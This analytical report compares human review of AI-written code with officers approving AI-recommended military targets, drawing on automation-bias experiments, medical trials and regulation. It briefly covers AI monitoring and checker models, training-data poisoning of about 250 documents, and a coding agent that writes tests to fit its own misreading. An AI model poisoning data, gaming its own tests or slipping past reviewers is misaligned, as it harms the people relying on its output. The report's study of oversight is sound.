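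In one of Khlaaf's own examples, someone caught a language model's mistake. Discussing a joint report by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, she described how the Israeli military used the model to translate intercepted Arabic. It mistranslated a reference to a payment as one to a payload, and people ended up on a target list. Khlaaf reasonably doubts that reviewers would always catch such errors under time pressure. Still, this output was checkable, because a person who reads Arabic and has the original message can correct such an error quickly. An officer who received only the English summary would have been far less likely to catch it.

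She also points out that targeting systems chain several algorithms, so one algorithm's mistakes feed into the next. If four steps are each right 90% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the chain is right only about 66% of the time. It will be right more often if a later step or a person corrects earlier mistakes. A coding agent can go wrong in the same way by misreading the task, planning around the misreading and then writing tests to match.

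Reviewers may also badly misjudge how accurate the machine is. Khlaaf told PBS about an Air Force targeting model that was 25% accurate in practice, though its developers thought it was 90% accurate. A reviewer who believed the developers' figure would have expected errors in one of every ten outputs rather than three of every four. The example predates current models and is weak evidence of their accuracy, but people can misjudge a new model in the same way when they use it in conditions its developers never tested.

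### Which military system resembles a code assistant?

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct published challenge to arguments that apply conclusions about one kind of AI to another. It sorts military AI into types, from maintenance software to drone swarms, and shows that each has its own problems. A face-recognition system such as Clearview AI's may match a photograph to the wrong person. Software that processes intercepted speech, such as a product sold by Primer, may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. These are different failures, so a critic can't use evidence that one system is unreliable to judge the other.

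Wood and colleagues don't discuss code assistants, and they claim only that criticisms "will not always transfer". They treat automation bias as a concern for decision-support systems in general. They also note that a system for processing intelligence and one for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistakes, with only the consequences differing. This doesn't refute the argument from code, but anyone who makes that argument needs to say which military system they mean.

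A chatbot that drafts intelligence reports is the closest counterpart to a code assistant. Both use language models to produce fluent, professionally formatted work that gives few signs of how it was made. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo came from such a chatbot. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that text from these models "washes away signals about who the author is", which removes context that people need to judge it. Commanders can't notice that a report sounds unlike the analyst they know if every report sounds the same.

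Software that draws boxes around vehicles is less like a code assistant, because an analyst can look at the picture and see whether the box contains a lorry without knowing how the model works. Lavender's scores reportedly came from phone records, contacts and changes of address, so the reviewer had no object to look at and would have had to go back through those records to check a score. Evidence from code probably applies best to written intelligence and worst to labels on clear images.

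It is unclear how much of Maven's targeting involves a language model. Hao cited reports that Claude had identified about 1,000 targets in Iran, but an article in Defense One (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other software and doesn't directly recommend targets. Manson likewise says that the language models speed up decisions while other models find the targets. If Manson and Defense One are right, an officer approving a Maven target relies mostly on image recognition and old databases, and studies of programmers are only loosely relevant.

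### Options that no reviewer sees

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that the more serious failure can come earlier, when software filters what reaches the reviewer's screen. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The screen shows one building in a bright box. The software has already dropped the other possible targets and the other ways of reading the evidence, so the commander can only approve the remaining option or let it go.

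Talbert insists that this is not automation bias, in which a person sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because automation bias also includes errors of omission, which arise from what the machine leaves out. The difference is whether the person could have found the missing information another way. A pilot whose autopilot fails to signal a loss of height can still read the altimeter, but Talbert's commander may have no other source to check.

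Detection rates, and the acceptance figures that make up much of the evidence on code, don't measure what the software leaves out. Suppose 50 buildings in an area contain weapons, and the software displays 40 buildings, only 30 of which contain weapons. A perfect reviewer rejects the ten wrong ones and scores 100%, but never learns about the 20 weapons stores the software missed. The omission that endangers civilians may be a fact about a building the software does display. Unconnected databases kept the analyst's note about the Minab school from the commanders, but an AI filter that ranked the note as unimportant would have had the same effect.

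Talbert's evidence is an anecdote from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras when an opponent left through a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a low priority and promoted better matches from elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the walk only after another sensor indicated that the person might have left. The analyst looked closely after something had gone wrong, as developers often do, and was lucky that a second sensor revealed the failure.

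Developers face a milder version of this problem. A coding agent delivers one finished change, so the reviewer doesn't see the designs it never tried or the file it should have edited. But the developer can open the rest of the project or ask for a different approach, and Claude Code's users have rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. A commander whose fuel is running out can't easily ask for the targets the software left out.

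The problem may also be growing as software takes over earlier steps. Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a human. Drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of them and that the human role at one was becoming supervisory. A person still made the final decision to strike, but fewer people helped shape what that person was deciding about.

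An enemy can exploit such a filter. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and one side lost about half its forces, though he concedes that the details are limited. Attackers also target programmers by planting malicious code in packages that developers download, and Khlaaf told PBS that, by Anthropic's account, about 250 documents in the training data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. But most bugs are accidents, whereas targeting staff work against people who study what the software detects and adapt to it, so an accuracy figure from last month's strikes may already be too high.

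### What medicine adds

Medicine falls between reviewing code and reviewing targets. A missed tumour can kill, but doctors usually find out eventually what was wrong with a patient, so researchers can count the mistakes.

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

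Experience helped a good deal but did not fully protect anyone. Jovchevski and colleagues caution against generalizing from this, since experienced pilots in a 1998 study were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Doctors who use language models have a similar problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the 11.6-point gap between the averages. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the training may have helped, but it clearly wasn't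 enough.

In these experiments, as in the ones on code and soldiers, researchers planted errors and watched people accept them. In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that instead tested whether patients did better overall. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

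Radiologists in the Swedish trial may well have made some mistakes by following the AI, as those in Dratsch's experiment did. Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose radiologists are right 75% of the time without AI, 82% of the time when its advice is correct and 45% when its advice is wrong. AI then improves their results as long as it is wrong less than about 19% of the time. Officers could likewise over-accept a machine's targets and still make fewer mistakes than they would without it. The argument from code would therefore not show that AI makes targeting worse, even if all its premises were true.

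Sweden's good result doesn't carry over to targeting either. The AI there influenced how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one read every image, so no patient was hidden from human review as an option can be in Talbert's trap. An enemy can also put out decoys, which have no equivalent in cancer screening. The Swedish researchers followed the women for two years to find out which cancers the screening had missed, whereas the US military couldn't say whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed al-Rawi.

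## What makes human review catch more errors?

Warning reviewers that a machine can be wrong is often not enough to make them catch its errors. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and Holbrook's participants knew the same about their robot, but both groups usually followed the bad advice. Other measures change the review process, such as making checks quicker or hiding the machine's answer until reviewers have given their own. Researchers have tested several of these measures on programmers or in other fields, but hardly any on people who approve targets.

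### Making each check cheaper

Reviewers have more reason to check code when a check takes less time or finds more errors, and small changes should help with both. The usual evidence is Jason Cohen's 2006 analysis of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. His company sold code-review software, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the fast reviewers may have had cleaner code. Splitting a change can also hide faults in how the pieces fit together.

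Tests make checking easier if someone other than the agent decides what the right result is. In 2024 Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. Their tool displayed short tests, the programmers marked whether each one matched what they wanted, and the tool used their answers to filter the AI's suggestions. Programmers judged AI-written code correctly more often with the tool than without it.

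Nobody can test a strike in advance, but a display can show the source and date of each piece of intelligence next to the target. Staff looking at the Minab site could then have seen within seconds how old its intelligence was. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers act on such dates. Lyell's students often missed errors that they could have caught by checking the drug reference built into their software, so the date probably has to be on the main screen. The software could also prevent staff from forwarding a target until someone has obtained a recent image.

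### Why explanations can raise approval without raising accuracy

An explanation should also make checking easier. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* with 34 people who had programming experience, about half of them professional developers. Each person decided whether to accept nine real changes to a public Python project, with advice from GPT-4o. For three changes, they saw only a recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw the AI's reasons, which averaged about 320 words. For the last three, they saw the reasons and could also read explanations attached to particular lines of code.

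| What participants saw | Followed the AI | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanation | 77% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

People trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanation, but they followed it most often when it gave only its reasons. Only the difference between following rates of 67% and 89% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A faulty shuffling routine also paired some code changes with certain kinds of explanation too often, so part of the difference may come from the code changes rather than the explanations.

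Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations gave people more to question. However, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision, so by that standard everyone who overrode it was wrong. One participant overrode the AI after noticing that its argument seemed to contradict its recommendation. A careful reviewer should do that, but here it led to the wrong answer. The project's decision is an imperfect standard, though, because maintainers sometimes reject sound code for other reasons.

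Because the AI was never wrong, the study can't show whether explanations help people catch its errors. Let q be the chance that the advice is right. Let x be how much an explanation raises the share of right advice that people follow, and y the same for wrong advice. When the only choices are to accept or reject, accuracy changes by

q × x − (1 − q) × y

The experiment measured only x, which was about 23 percentage points for the list of reasons. Suppose y is also 23 points, because people can't tell good reasons from bad ones. If the AI is right half the time, people follow it much more often without becoming more accurate, because the gain and the loss cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by about 18 points, but the share of its errors they catch falls by 23 points. A team fixing minor bugs might accept that trade, but it is harder to defend when a missed error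 could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people used an AI's help to judge whether product reviews were positive or to answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and an explanation can sound just as sensible when the answer is wrong.

Explanations work better when they give the reviewer something to verify. In five experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people an AI's suggestions for the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. In targeting, a dated photograph with the supposed barracks marked on it gives a reviewer much more to check than the statement "this building matches the profile of a barracks." *Black Box Warfare* is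 the nearest test in targeting, but greater willingness to approve strikes doesn't show that explanations helped soldiers catch bad ones.

### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

Reviewers who reach their own conclusion first can compare it with the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants most disliked the designs that worked best, which may make those designs hard to introduce at work.

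Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's output can also make them too reluctant to change their minds. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This step may therefore catch more errors but also lead reviewers to reject some good advice, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right.

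Before opening an agent's diff, a code reviewer could write down which files the change should affect and what could go wrong. No experiment with AI-written code appears to have tried this. In simulated targeting, the experiments by Holbrook and by Kahn and colleagues both asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. Holbrook's participants still reversed most of the decisions that the robot disputed, so having an opinion is not enough when the evidence for it is no longer available. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, so they can't show whether deciding first helped.

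Requiring a written reason is a milder version of the same idea. In a pilot with five people, Gao and colleagues noticed that some were rushing, so they made everyone in the main study justify each decision. Even then, the fastest decision took 11 seconds, so some people evidently learn to write a reason quickly.

### Keeping reviewers alert

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. So as a machine improves, people may become more likely to miss the errors it still makes.

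Airports respond by planting errors. Their X-ray systems insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. This looks reasonable for other reviewers too. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 items are wrong. Adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong items to 10%. If miss rates then fell from 30% to 16%, as in Wolfe's experiment, reviewers would miss 1.6 real errors instead of 3. They would have 10% more items to look at, and probably more false alarms. That is a lot of extra work to catch office typos, but it is worth doing when an error could misdirect a missile.

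Anthropic planted dangerous commands in coding sessions to measure how many of them people caught. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, either for AI-written code or for targeting. In targeting, the software would have to remove any fake target as soon as someone approved it, and a fault in that step could be deadly, so training exercises are a safer place to start.

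Training can also show reviewers how the machine fails. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice. Some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. Telling reviewers which errors they missed should have a similar effect, and learning immediately whether each answer was right seems to have helped participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Software teams can tell a reviewer which approved change caused a failure, but an army can give comparable feedback only if it investigates whom it hit.

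### Fewer items, or more time for each

Buçinca's 30-second wait is one of the few direct tests of a minimum time. Other evidence comes from software, in Cohen's findings on fast reviewers and the decline in Anthropic's testers' catch rate over long sessions. Neither came from an experiment that set a limit, and people who click quickly may differ from others in more than speed. No published targeting experiment has tested a minimum time or a limit on session length.

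Requiring a minimum review time in targeting would undo some of the speed the software was built to provide. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a Maven user needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it.

A minimum review time need not be impractical. Suppose a cell of 20 people, the size in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets. At 340 strikes a day, the average for the first 38 days of the Iran war, they would have 42 minutes of one person's time per strike. If they considered five candidates for every strike, they would have about 8 minutes per candidate. A ten-minute minimum would limit them to 1,440 candidates a day when they needed 1,700, so commanders would have to add a few reviewers or order fewer strikes. Extra time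 would have done little to help Lavender's reviewers catch errors, though, if they spent it confirming that the target was male.

### A second AI as checker

An automatic check stopped 89% of the commands Anthropic planted, while human testers stopped 13.6%. If the two missed commands independently of each other, about 9.5% would get past both, compared with 11% for the automatic check alone, so the person would add very little on this task. People may add more on other tasks, such as noticing that a command is harmless in itself but isn't what they asked for.

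Errors in separately developed systems may not be independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, probably because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Language models also make the same errors as each other. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those models are now old, but newer ones may also share training data and methods.

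A checker with different information is more useful than another model reading the same file. A second AI that consulted only the outdated Minab record would probably have agreed that the school was a military building. After the strike, some experts proposed a comparison with public maps, which would draw on a separate source.

### Is final approval the wrong place to catch errors?

Some critics think this effort goes into the wrong stage, because an officer at the end of the chain inherits mistakes that other people had years to correct. Small Wars Journal quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker as saying of Minab that "people failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told the same outlet that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions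 determine what happens.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made a broader version of the argument in 2022. After examining 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, he concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies help agencies justify using faulty tools. He would require agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

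Fixing errors early has an advantage because correcting one database entry protects every later target list, while a reviewer has to catch the same error each time it appears. If 10% of items are wrong and reviewers catch 20% of those errors, halving the share of wrong items to 5% lets through as few errors as raising the detection rate to 60%. Cleaning up data may well be easier than tripling the share of errors that tired reviewers catch.

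But late checks still stop some errors, including ones that no earlier check could have found. Their weakness is a reason to fix the data first, but not to remove them. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air. Even a perfectly maintained database can't show that a family walked into a building ten minutes ago. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts much of the objection. It argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions where autonomous weapons are most useful, such as when speed is needed. It still calls for Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

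### What the rules require

Most rules on military AI require a human decision or judgement without specifying how well the person must check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer by requiring companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

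Laux and Ruschemeier see two problems with the duty to enable awareness of the bias. First, it falls on the provider, but the organisation using the system controls other causes of the bias, such as workload. That organisation must appoint competent overseers, but the awareness duty doesn't apply to it. Second, the duty is hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Awareness is also a modest requirement, given how little warnings achieved in the experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias.

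The article does not cover military targeting or code review. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary code assistants.

| Rule | Does it cover software that recommends targets? | What it asks of human review | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, if the use is exclusively military | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Yes |
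| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Mainly when it is part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Within the Pentagon |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Training to reduce automation bias | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mostly not, if a person approves each target | Still under negotiation | No |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and its standard of "appropriate" human judgment leaves commanders wide discretion. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". The deadline was 3 September, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 version.

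Some members of Congress want to put the policy into law so that a president could not change it alone. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the two armed services committees, argues that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. In June, the Senate committee adopted Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to write the 2023 directive into the annual defence bill. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the amendment was necessary but not enough, and that oversight needed to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

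Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate House bill from July that would also make human oversight a legal requirement. Its sponsors say it would prevent intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Much depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name is still a human decision-maker.

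The Pentagon regulates AI-written code separately. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as a set of voluntary commitments covering decision-support systems as well as weapons (discussed in the law-journal note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 2023). The November 2023 version names automation bias and calls on states to reduce it by training the people who use or approve military AI. This provision applies more directly to officers who approve targets than anything in the EU Act, but no state faces a legal penalty for ignoring it.

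A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years and was still meeting on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Its talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which leaves out most systems where an officer approves each target. Separate UN discussions in June covered military AI more widely. Human Rights Watch called for keeping the speed and scale of operations within what people can mentally handle in its briefing for those discussions, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). A limit on volume or a minimum review time would be one way to do that.

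### What witnesses told Congress in September

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were speaking to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can investigate but can't advance legislation. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raised the "erosion of meaningful human control" and specifically included decision-support systems, which the weapons rules mostly leave out.

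The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. Some of their organisations want much more than better review. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published in June, calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. None of the witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which are best placed to know how many of Maven's recommendations officers reject.
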